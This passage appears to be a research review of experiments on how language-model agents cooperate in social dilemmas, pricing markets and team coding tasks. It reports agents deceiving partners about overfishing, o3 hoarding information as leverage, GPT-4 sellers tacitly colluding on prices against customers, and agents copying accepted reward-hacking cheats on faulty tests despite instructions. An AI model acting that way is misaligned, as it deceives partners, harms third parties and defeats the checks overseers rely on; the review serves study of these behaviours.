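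Every figure is lower with reasoning, but the size of the drop varies widely. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperated almost every time when it reasoned. DeepSeek-V3 gave away half its points in the dictator game, so selfishness doesn't explain why it rarely cooperated. It may have recognized the prisoner's dilemma as a textbook problem whose standard answer is to defect.

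In the dictator game, nobody can repay or punish the giver, so a player who cares only about its own points gives nothing. The reasoning models gave between 28% and 42%. People typically give 20 to 30%, according to the human benchmarks in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. "Calculated greed" therefore describes the models' behavior in this game poorly. It fits the prisoner's dilemma better, where three of the four reasoning models cooperated in at most 16% of trials, compared with about 37% for people in one-shot experiments.

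Three other games measured whether models would give up points to punish someone. In one, a player had taken points from another, and the model could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o did this in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. The Gemini reasoning model also punished less often than its non-reasoning counterpart, but DeepSeek-R1 punished slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3 in this game. The drop in cooperation was more consistent than any change in punishment.

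Three of the four pairs consist of separate models. Li and Shirado assume that models from the same family share much of their training data and methods, but o1 went through training that GPT-4o did not, and that training could have changed how it treats other players as well as how long it thinks. The fourth pair is Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, which users can switch on and off. Among the models that cooperated by default, it had by far the smallest drop in cooperation.

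### Ten rounds with the same partners

Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four, in every possible mixture, and had each group play ten rounds of the public goods game. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players earned 740.

These numbers must be gains above the points that players received at the start of each round, because four players who kept everything for ten rounds would already have 4,000 points between them. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so a gain of 3,932 means that players contributed in 98% of decisions. A gain of 740 means that they contributed in 18.5%, in line with the rate of about 20% that Li and Shirado report for o1. Counting the starting points as well, members of all-GPT-4o groups finished with about 1,983 points each and members of all-o1 groups with about 1,185. The GPT-4o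 players therefore had about 1.7 times as many points, which is still a large difference but much smaller than the fivefold difference in gains.

In mixed groups, o1 earned more by free-riding, but GPT-4o contributed less over time and o1 contributed more, so the gap between them narrowed. In groups with two of each model, the share of decisions to contribute fell from 57.5% to below 50%. Although o1 adapted to its partners, its contributions rose less than GPT-4o's fell.

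Whether o1 played badly depends on what it could know. The first prompt described future interaction as "uncertain" and didn't mention that there would be ten rounds. From the second round on, players knew from the prompt that they would play again with the same group, but not for how long. So the argument that keeping is correct in a one-shot game applies only to the first round.

Even that first decision was less clear than it looks. If partners contribute until somebody keeps and then stop for good, keeping in the first round gains 50 points if the game ends there but loses 850 overall if it lasts ten rounds. Contributing is therefore the better choice if the chance of a ten-round game is above 50/900, or about 6%. In later rounds with such partners, contributing is better whenever the chance of another round is at least one in three.

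In the actual all-o1 groups, however, most of a player's partners usually kept their points, and a player who contributed alone would have lost 50 points a round. Each o1 player could therefore be responding well to the other three while all four did badly. These groups never reached the better equilibrium, in which everyone contributes.

### A game with rewards and punishments

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of the same model played fifteen rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6. In one of the groups, members could then spend up to 20 more tokens on sanctions. Each token either rewarded another member with one token or fined it three. Agents could see the last five rounds, but the researchers changed the agents'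 labels every round, so no agent could single out another for what it had done in earlier rounds.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | Average payoff per round | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 46.83 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 41.40 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 45.71 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 48.07 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 36.95 | 30% |
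| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 41.47 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 43.71 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 43.49 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 39.83 | 69% |

The four ordinary models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. People in the experiment that inspired the game averaged 18.3 tokens, close to Llama's figure, but they relied mostly on punishment, while the language models used rewards more often. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini with other payoffs and with a prompt written as a story, and the contrast between the two models remained.

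Payoffs didn't closely follow contributions, because sanctions also reduced them. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total payoff, so without sanctions the average payoff would be 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution. For GPT-4o, which hardly ever punished, this gives 48.2, almost exactly what it earned. At high effort, o3-mini should have earned 47.5 by the same formula, but it earned 36.95, less than the 40 it would have received if nobody had contributed or punished. Each token spent on a fine reduces the combined payoff of the two agents involved by four tokens. Agents in the o3-mini groups lost far more by punishing one another than by holding back contributions. GPT-4o-mini also lost heavily to sanctions and earned less than o1-preview despite contributing generously.

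The results for o3-mini also complicate the link between reasoning and selfishness. The model contributed more at each higher setting of reasoning effort, although the researchers ran the high setting only once because of its cost. This is the only comparison in their study that changes the amount of reasoning while keeping the model the same.

The study compares models trained to reason with models that were not, but even the latter did some reasoning, because every model had to justify its decisions in writing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort these justifications into categories. Cooperative arguments were 63 percentage points more common among models whose cooperation grew than in o1-mini, whose cooperation collapsed. o1-mini appealed more often to the Nash equilibrium and the benefits of free-riding. A justification may rationalize a choice rather than cause it, so these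 texts show which ideas accompany defection but not necessarily what produces it.

Both studies tested some of the first reasoning models, which developers have since replaced several times. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their games between January and March 2025, and Li and Shirado used models from the same period.

### The same model with more reasoning

The cross-provider comparison of 25 models from 2026 includes a better test. Its prompts labelled the actions with neutral letters and stated the number of rounds, usually ten. The models played ten kinds of cooperation game against other models and against fixed rules such as tit-for-tat. In three pairs of models, one has a separate thinking phase and the other doesn't. The Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs each compare the same model with the phase on and off, while DeepSeek-V3 and R1 also differ in training.

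| Without thinking phase → with it | Cooperation overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% → 39.3% | 68.5% → 67.9% | 5.1% → 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% → 26.5% | 54.0% → 50.1% | 11.1% → 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 31.0% → 36.6% | 54.8% → 50.7% | 8.8% → 22.8% |

None of these pairs shows a drop like GPT-4o's, from 96% to 33%. DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated more than its ordinary one, apparently because it was more forgiving. It was slightly less likely to return cooperation but much more likely to cooperate after a defection. This has both benefits and drawbacks in games where some partners always defect.

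A likely reason for the small effects is that models in this study often wrote out some reasoning even without the thinking phase, so turning it on added private reasoning to reasoning that was already visible in the answer. In Li and Shirado's experiment, most of the drop in cooperation came in the first five or six reasoning steps, so if a model already writes a few sentences about its choice, further reasoning may not reduce its cooperation much.

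Results across studies support this explanation but can't confirm it. Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed every time when Li and Shirado asked for an immediate answer. In the cross-provider comparison, it cooperated 8.3% of the time, and only 12.8% in the first round, before any partner could have defected. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in only 19.9% of decisions in that comparison, but contributed 94% of its tokens in the game with sanctions. With reasoning switched off, Llama-3.3-70B also cooperated in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026). DeepSeek-V3 fits this explanation less well. It contributed in 23% of Li and Shirado's trials without reasoning, yet contributed 72% of its tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, where it justified each decision.

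These tests also differ in their wording, their payoffs and whether players know when the game ends. Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma described cooperation as giving points to a partner, while the cross-provider prompts listed the payoffs for choosing either of two letters. Switching tests changed a model's cooperation as much as reasoning ever did, so a single percentage is weak evidence of how cooperative a model is in general.

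### Developers and generations

In the cross-provider comparison, a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than whether it had a thinking phase. Under the same conditions, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while among Google's it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. If reasoning pushed models toward defection, cooperation should have dropped across the industry as developers moved to reasoning models.

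The study's larger models are harder to compare with these because they faced only fixed rules and played a single trial for each combination of game and rule. Under those conditions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48.4% of decisions and GPT-5.3 in 23.0%, so even neighboring versions can differ widely. The study infers that each company's training shapes a "strategic personality". Training is a likely cause, but the comparison can't identify which part of it is responsible.

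*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* compares two generations of models from the same three companies in a twenty-round prisoner's dilemma. The older, non-reasoning models cooperated in 43 to 57% of rounds and the newer reasoning models in 52 to 57%. These figures are averages across scripted partners, and cooperation varied with the partner's script. With a generous partner, which always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, the reasoning models cooperated 91% of the time and the older ones 74%. With a partner scripted to extort a larger share, the reasoning models cooperated only 18% of the time.

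The reasoning models also cooperated every time in the harmony game, where cooperating always pays best, compared with about 60% for the older models. A completely selfish player would cooperate in this game too, so the improvement shows a better grasp of the payoffs but isn't evidence of kindness. When the researchers reduced the amount of thinking, the newer models still did better than the older ones, which suggests that part of the improvement came from training. The two generations also differ in size and in many other ways, and the newer models had to explain every choice, while the older ones did so only in a separate set of runs.

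### When helping costs nothing

In a social dilemma, a model might defect to beat the other players or because it has correctly worked out that cooperating would lose it points. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed the second reason by designing a game in which agents lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model work for twenty rounds, with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces. Agents can ask one another for pieces and send as many as they like without penalty, and a sender keeps its own copy. Every agent is instructed to cooperate and to maximize the group's total revenue.

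An agent earns money only from tasks it completes itself, so sending a piece neither helps nor hurts the sender. A purely selfish agent would be indifferent, and an agent that follows its instructions would send everything others ask for. A simple program that does so completes 204 tasks on average.

Agents can fall short of that total because they don't share or because they manage their own work badly. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, the system asks for every missing piece, and the agents only have to send pieces and submit finished tasks. With automatic sharing, every request succeeds, and the agents only have to ask for the right pieces and submit finished tasks. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of the program's total.

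| Model | Nothing automated | Automatic requests | Automatic sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

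o3 is the clearest case of a model failing to cooperate. It completed nearly all possible tasks when information was shared automatically, but few when it had to do the sharing itself. In 39.3% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Yadav and colleagues found no such language in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. o3's partners were copies of itself with the same instructions, so it had less reason to haggle than it might have had with rivals. When the researchers added a bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, o3's output nearly tripled.

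The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. With nothing automated, it answered 94.6% of requests and its groups completed about 103 tasks. Automatic requests should only have made the work easier, yet they reduced the total to about 35. Since o3-mini shared willingly when other agents asked, this drop isn't clear evidence that it was uncooperative. The number of automatic requests may have confused it, because the system sent one to every holder of every missing piece in every round.

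Yadav and colleagues emphasize that more capable models were not more cooperative. The correlation between a model's general ability and its score when nothing was automated was 0.16, but with only eight models, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The study also doesn't compare the same model with and without reasoning. It does show that a model can reason without withholding, since Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers and shared almost everything.

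### Reasoning toward cooperation

Reasoning can also support cooperation. If two players are certain to make the same choice because they are copies of the same program, each does better by cooperating, because the only other possible outcome is that both defect. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models played a prisoner's dilemma after learning how similar their partner was to them. Six of the nine models always defected when the reported similarity was 0% and always cooperated when it was 100%. More reasoning effort brought the models' choices closer to the formal theory of cooperation between similar players.

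Some recent models still have a strong tendency to cooperate. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models cooperated more than people did, even when the actions had neutral color names.

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) tests some of the newest models to face such choices. The models choose between work packages that earn credits for themselves or for another model. Each model pays 10 credits a round to keep running and shuts down if its balance drops below zero. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 valued credits for nearly any other model as highly as its own, and it accepted its own shutdown to keep the other model running. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued the other model's credits equally only if that model was described as a continuation or copy of itself, or as having similar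 goals.

Both models reasoned before choosing, so Fable's generosity shows that a reasoning model can be very generous. Perrault and Wilder didn't test either model with reasoning switched off, so their experiment can't show whether Fable was generous because of its reasoning or in spite of it. They also warn that how the prompt describes the task and the model's role can dramatically change what current models do.

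## Does a model's cooperation respond to the situation it is in?

A cooperative default suits its environment only if something switches it on where cooperation benefits the agent and off where it doesn't. Useful cues would be the payoffs, the chance of meeting the same partner again, and what that partner has done so far. The wording of the prompt also affects what models do, but it is a good cue only while it correlates with the others.

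### What the actions are called

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested this on the three models that had cooperated in all fifty rounds (Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B) and on the much smaller Llama-3-8B, which had almost always defected. They instructed every model to maximize its own total payoff over many rounds. They then changed the description of the game step by step. The table shows how often the first of the two players cooperated, averaged over several runs.

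| Description of the game | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named "Prisoner's Dilemma", equilibrium stated | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium no longer stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Neutral description, same payoffs | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral description, every payoff doubled plus one | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Neutral description, actions called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

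For the larger models, only the last step made much difference. Doubling every payoff and adding one leaves the trade-offs unchanged, so their steady cooperation under the new payoffs doesn't show that they ignore payoffs. The smallest model went from almost never cooperating to cooperating in about half of all rounds once the game was no longer named, so it had probably been responding to the famous name rather than the payoffs.

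Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then tested the models on 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels, six of which were social dilemmas. In these six, the first player cooperated in 0 to 39% of rounds for the three larger models, none of which settled into full cooperation. Llama-3-8B cooperated 95% of the time in one of the six. These figures cover only the first player. The reported distances to equilibrium imply that the second Llama-3-70B player cooperated in roughly 50 to 70% of rounds in three of the dilemmas. Neutral wording therefore produced mixed play more than consistent defection.

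The random games also give a rough test of whether cooperation depends on the payoffs. In one dilemma, mutual cooperation would have raised the pair's combined payoff from 6 points a round to 14, yet no model's first player cooperated more than 8% of the time. In the dilemma where Llama-3-8B cooperated so often, the combined payoff would have risen only from 11 to 13. There is no sign in these results that models cooperated more where there was more to gain, but six games are too few to be sure.

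Nor did the neutral wording reveal skilled calculators. Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium in 42% of the 48 games, and Llama-3-70B in none.

### Inside the network

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the "logit lens" to study how the words take effect inside the models. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, and the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion after each earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would have answered if it had stopped there.

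One test used fifty prompts in which both players had defected in every earlier round. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, "Defect" was the more likely answer throughout the first 24. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95% near the end, before the last layer cut it to 39%. In Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, it made the same late jump, to 97%, and ended at 82% and 59%, respectively. When the labels were "Circle" and "Square" instead, Llama-3-8B showed no late jump toward cooperation.

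Lekeas and Stamatopoulos interpret the jump as an override that suppresses equilibrium play. But the early lean toward "Defect" could simply reflect the prompts, where that word fills the history. With neutral labels, the model's final answer mostly repeated whichever action filled the history. The models also played so poorly without the override that it is hard to argue it hides a skill. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also claim that the size of the last layer's correction matches how each model plays when it reasons, but their own figures contradict this. Llama-3-70B ended with the highest probability of cooperating, but it almost always defected in games where it reasoned step by step.

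The steering test is better evidence because it changes the network instead of only observing it. The researchers computed the average difference between Llama-3-8B's activity on contrasting prompts, then pushed its activity along the direction of that difference while it processed the game. Pushing one way cut the probability of cooperation from 39% to 0.5%. Pushing the other way raised it to 97%, although pushes that strong also garbled the model's writing. In a gentler version, they fixed the activity along that direction at one point in one layer. This let them set the probability anywhere from 0 to 92.5% while the writing stayed fluent.

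It is less clear what the direction represents. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated the calculation on fresh prompts, they got an almost unrelated direction that barely worked in the gentler test. They also tried the original direction in the stag hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but either can catch a hare alone. The "cooperative" push made the model choose the hare more often, so the direction can't control cooperativeness in general. All four models date from 2024, and the researchers steered only the smallest, which also defected in the named game.

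### How models respond to a partner

Wording alone can't explain the larger models' cooperation, because they stopped cooperating when their partner wouldn't. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired each of them with Llama-3-8B in the named game, the larger model cooperated in no more than about three of the fifty rounds, judging by the distances to equilibrium. Any two of the larger models cooperated throughout when paired with each other.

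So neither "always cooperate" nor "pick whichever option has the nicer name" fully describes what these models do. The labels seem to start the cooperation, and the partner's moves determine whether it lasts. This is quite a good rule for the fifty-round game. Cooperating with a defector for three rounds loses 3 points, while cooperating with a willing partner for all fifty earns 100 points more than mutual defection would.

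Models differ in how they react to a defection. DeepSeek's reasoning model was more likely than its ordinary one to cooperate after being cheated. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection. This is in effect the grim rule, which limits a player's losses to a cheat but lets one accidental defection end cooperation for good.

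Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament against 240 programmed rules, using Axelrod's payoffs. Matches either lasted fifty rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The models tended to cooperate first, to retaliate, and to forgive some defections. They often settled into mutual cooperation with cooperative rules and defected more against rules that mostly defected. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models did at least as well as the best rules, but they measure success largely by how often and by how much a model outscored its opponent. This is a poor measure of how well a player cooperates, because tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent and still won both of Axelrod's tournaments.

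In another test, the opponent changed its rule mid-match. The results table shows the best model adapting in 3.7 rounds and ten human volunteers in 5.4, but elsewhere Singh and colleagues write that the models adapted more slowly than people. Some payoffs also look wrong, if they are averages per round. The table gives 4.25 points for a player who cooperates 81% of the time, but such a player can earn at most about 3.4 points a round in this game. The tournament is decent evidence that models react to their partners, but not of how quickly or profitably they do so.

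### What a model believes about people

An agent that meets a stranger has no earlier moves to react to, so it must rely on what it expects of strangers in general. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed those expectations in copies of the model Qwen3-32B by training each version on about 12,000 invented news articles, research papers and forum threads. Across versions, the documents described the same sorts of tasks that people give to AI assistants and differed only in the users' motives. Most users wanted to help others in the prosocial version and to exploit them in the antisocial version.

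The copies then played a trust game. Each copy had $10 and decided how much to send to a partner. Any money it sent was tripled, and the partner could return some of it. In the conditions below, the copy first saw a record of ten earlier exchanges, in which the partner had returned either a lot or very little.

| Partner and record | Sent by prosocial copies | Sent by antisocial copies |
|---|---|---|
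| Person who returned a lot | about $8.60 | $7.30 |
| AI-assistant user who returned a lot | about $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Random device that returned a lot | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Person who returned little | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device that returned little | $5.40 | $7.19 |

Both versions sent people more after a good record than after a bad one, so both responded to evidence. But a player who only wants money should send the same amount whenever the record is the same, and the antisocial copies sent $7.19 to a stingy device and almost nothing to an equally stingy person. They also sent a generous AI-assistant user less than half as much as the prosocial copies did, although in a separate question both versions expected about $15 back from sending the full $10. The prosocial copies became more trusting after more evidence of exploitation, sending a person nothing after three bad exchanges but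 $4.30 after ten.

In this game, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the labels in the prompt had a large effect on models even though they could also see the relevant numbers.

### Where the default comes from

Li and Shirado suspected that human raters had taught language models to be generous. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found some evidence against this in one model, the base version of Llama-3-8B, which was trained only to predict text. When they applied the logit lens, the model's preference for "Cooperate" in the late layers was even stronger, at about 99%, and the last layer didn't reduce it. They suggest that the model absorbed the tendency from human writing, which is mostly cooperative in tone, but they didn't test this.

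A small share of the training text can shift a model's expectations. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, copies trained on text that included 1% antisocial documents endorsed the antisocial account of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% for copies trained only on ordinary web text.

If a model's tendency to cooperate comes from human text, it might carry useful information about the situations people write about. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, found this for simpler tasks. They had a language model invent thousands of everyday learning problems, such as predicting people's weight from the calories they eat. About three quarters of the relationships in these problems were straight lines, mostly rising, and the problems resembled real datasets in this and several other ways. Neural networks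 trained on the invented problems then learned much as people did in 15 experiments. Text evidently teaches a model something about the structure of everyday tasks. But none of these tasks involved another player, and a model that can invent a typical problem may still be bad at solving it.

Even an accurate picture of how people treat each other might mislead an AI agent. People mostly write about encounters between people, who tend to have names, reputations and a chance of meeting again. An agent may deal with a copy of itself, or with a stranger that can return under a new name. In human writing, an action called cooperation usually benefits somebody, and an opponent who knows this can call whatever it wants the agent to do "cooperation". How well the cues in human writing serve agents depends on how common such encounters are, which none of these experiments measures.

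### One agent that breaks its promises

Kumar and colleagues also tested what a group of cooperative agents can do about an exploiter. In the test, five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and double back to 100.

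Five copies of the unaltered model kept the lake's fish stock from collapsing for all twelve months in every run. When an antisocial copy replaced one of them, none of 15 groups lasted the year, and the average group lasted 3.7 months. With a prosocial replacement, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year. The antisocial copy took an average of 23.3 tons in the first month. In 82% of the months after it had made a promise, it caught more than promised.

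The others noticed and objected, but their only other option was to catch more themselves, which would empty the lake sooner. In one run, the antisocial agent planned to catch 12 tons instead of the agreed 10 because the excess "can be easily explained away". It then told the group that it hadn't meant any harm. Leniency toward apparent accidents was profitable for the people in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment, where a computer really did reverse some moves at random, but an agent that can fake an accident can exploit that leniency.

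### Sellers that don't undercut each other

Cooperation can also succeed for the agents and their owners at the expense of somebody outside the game. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each unit costs 1 to supply. With their demand formula, the competitive price is about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92. If a seller could choose only between these two prices, its profits per period would be:

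| Seller's price | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.92 | 33.7 | 11.8 |
| 1.47 | 36.6 | 22.2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which "cooperating" means keeping the price high. Each seller earns more by charging the lower price, whatever the rival does, but both earn more if they both charge 1.92 than if they both charge the lower price. Customers then pay about 30% more per unit and buy 73 units instead of 94.

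The agents were instructed to maximize long-run profit. Their instructions did not suggest colluding, and the agents could communicate only through their prices, yet they kept prices above the competitive level. When the instructions emphasized long-run profit, total profits came close to a monopolist's. When the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more units, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

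The prospect of retaliation explains part of this. When Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes to itself with a sentence about avoiding a price war, its next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices for several periods before relenting. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that an older kind of learning program behaved similarly, punishing a price cut for a limited time and gradually returning to cooperation.

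These agents wrote out their reasoning before setting each price, and Fish and colleagues got the same result in 2026 with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. So reasoning doesn't always undermine cooperation. An agent with an explicit long-term goal, a single rival and a record of that rival's prices has good reason not to undercut the rival, and it can work this out in its chain of thought.

How much agents cooperate depends heavily on what they can see. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using the same kind of model in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Some agents saw every past price, including the rival's, and set a new price each period. Others saw only a summary of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 periods. Customers kept 15% of the available surplus with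 the first setup and 95% with the second. In a market with less similar products, hiding the rival's price or summarizing the history each removed roughly half of the price increase.

That pattern fits the theory of repeated games, because a seller can reward or punish only what it can observe. But hiding prices doesn't guarantee competition. In one run, an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices learned from its own sales that high prices were safe, because the rival kept charging them too. Bichler and colleagues also ran a few markets with the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Prices stayed high with and without reasoning, but in one market with reasoning, a single seller took 96% of the profit.

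Real markets may be less favorable to collusion than these. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that high prices are harder to sustain when sellers differ in patience, because the less patient seller has more reason to undercut. Still, older pricing software has already had such effects outside the laboratory. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German filling stations that found higher margins where two local rivals had both adopted pricing software, but not where only one had.

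The sellers' restraint meets the definition of ecological rationality because it achieves their users' goals in the environment where the sellers use it. That definition does not consider the customers' interests, so showing that a default is well adapted does not show that it is desirable.

### Copying an accepted cheat

Agents in a team also have to learn what the team considers normal. Copying accepted work is usually sensible, because accepted work tends to be good. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, examined what happens when it isn't. Agents wrote programs that had to pass automatic tests, but one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

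Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' code that showed which submissions the automatic check had accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The label caused part of the copying. Adding one line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate cut copying from 96% to 68%. The copying that remained suggests a second cause, which Vaid acknowledges: the record shows agents a method that passes. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Some of the effect isn't social. With no teammates to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions merely stated that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted.

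Honest teammates could help prevent cheating if they spoke up early. After a warning in the team's chat about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% cheated if the check had already accepted the cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the unlabeled code of six neighbors. With one cheater planted at the start, the share of agents cheating grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second programming problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

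Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but every other OpenAI model that Vaid tested also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did not, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This shows that a model can read a team's record without adopting the team's standards. Other Anthropic models may behave differently, since other researchers found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

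## Do longer memory and more reasoning help in long games?

In *The Memory Curse*, published in May 2026, Jiayuan Liu and colleagues found that language models often cooperated less when they could see more of the past. This happened even though an agent that can see eighty past rounds can do everything that an agent with two can, by ignoring the other 78.

Seven models with downloadable weights played four games, each against copies of itself. The prompt included the rules, a 99% chance of another round, and an instruction to maximize total payoff in the long run. Matches lasted up to 500 rounds, and the limit on how much history agents saw ranged from 0 to 80 rounds. In the main experiment, the models reasoned before every choice.

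Two of the games were the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5. In the trust game, each player gets 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, and defecting on a cooperator can earn 20. In the traveler's dilemma, both players name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that many points. If they differ, both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Naming 4 against a 5 therefore earns 6 instead of 5. Players gain by undercutting any number above 2, so the only equilibrium of the one-shot game is for both to name 2. Liu and colleagues count only naming 5 as cooperation.

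### Cooperation at different history limits

The table shows how often the models cooperated in seven of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4% | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 25.9% | 88.9% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
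| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2% | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
| Mistral-7B, public goods game | 65.6% | 74.9% | 60.1% | 50.3% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5% | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

Cooperation fell with longer history in 18 of the 28 combinations. As the history limit rose from two rounds to 80, cooperation in these combinations dropped by 3 to 85 percentage points, and by more than 20 points in all but three, which all involved Mistral-7B. In the other ten combinations, cooperation mostly stayed above 95% once the agents could see a couple of rounds. The same model could fall into different groups in different games. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma at every history limit from 1 to 80, but in only 7.3% of its trust game decisions at the 80-round limit.

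Models usually did worst with no history, which fits game theory, since players can't respond to moves they can't see. When they could see only one past round, all seven models cooperated at least 99% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma.

Some of the drops look worse than they were. With eighty rounds of memory, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated only 8% of the time in the traveler's dilemma, but it still earned 3.97 points a round out of a possible 5, so it must mostly have claimed 4. Averaging over long matches can also exaggerate a drop. Liu and colleagues describe matches of 500 rounds, but if each round really had a 99% chance of being followed by another, fewer than one match in a hundred would last that long. An average over 500 rounds gives full weight to late rounds that the agents had little reason to expect. By that measure, Gemma-3-12B's trust game payoff was 40% lower with eighty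 rounds of memory than with two, but the loss was 28% when Liu and colleagues weighted each round by the chance of reaching it.

### Changing what the record contains

Liu and colleagues think the agents get stuck because one defection provokes another, both stay visible for many rounds, and the growing list of defections makes the next one more likely. To test whether the cause was the content of the record or just its length, they kept 80 rounds in the prompt of the trust game but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which both players cooperated.

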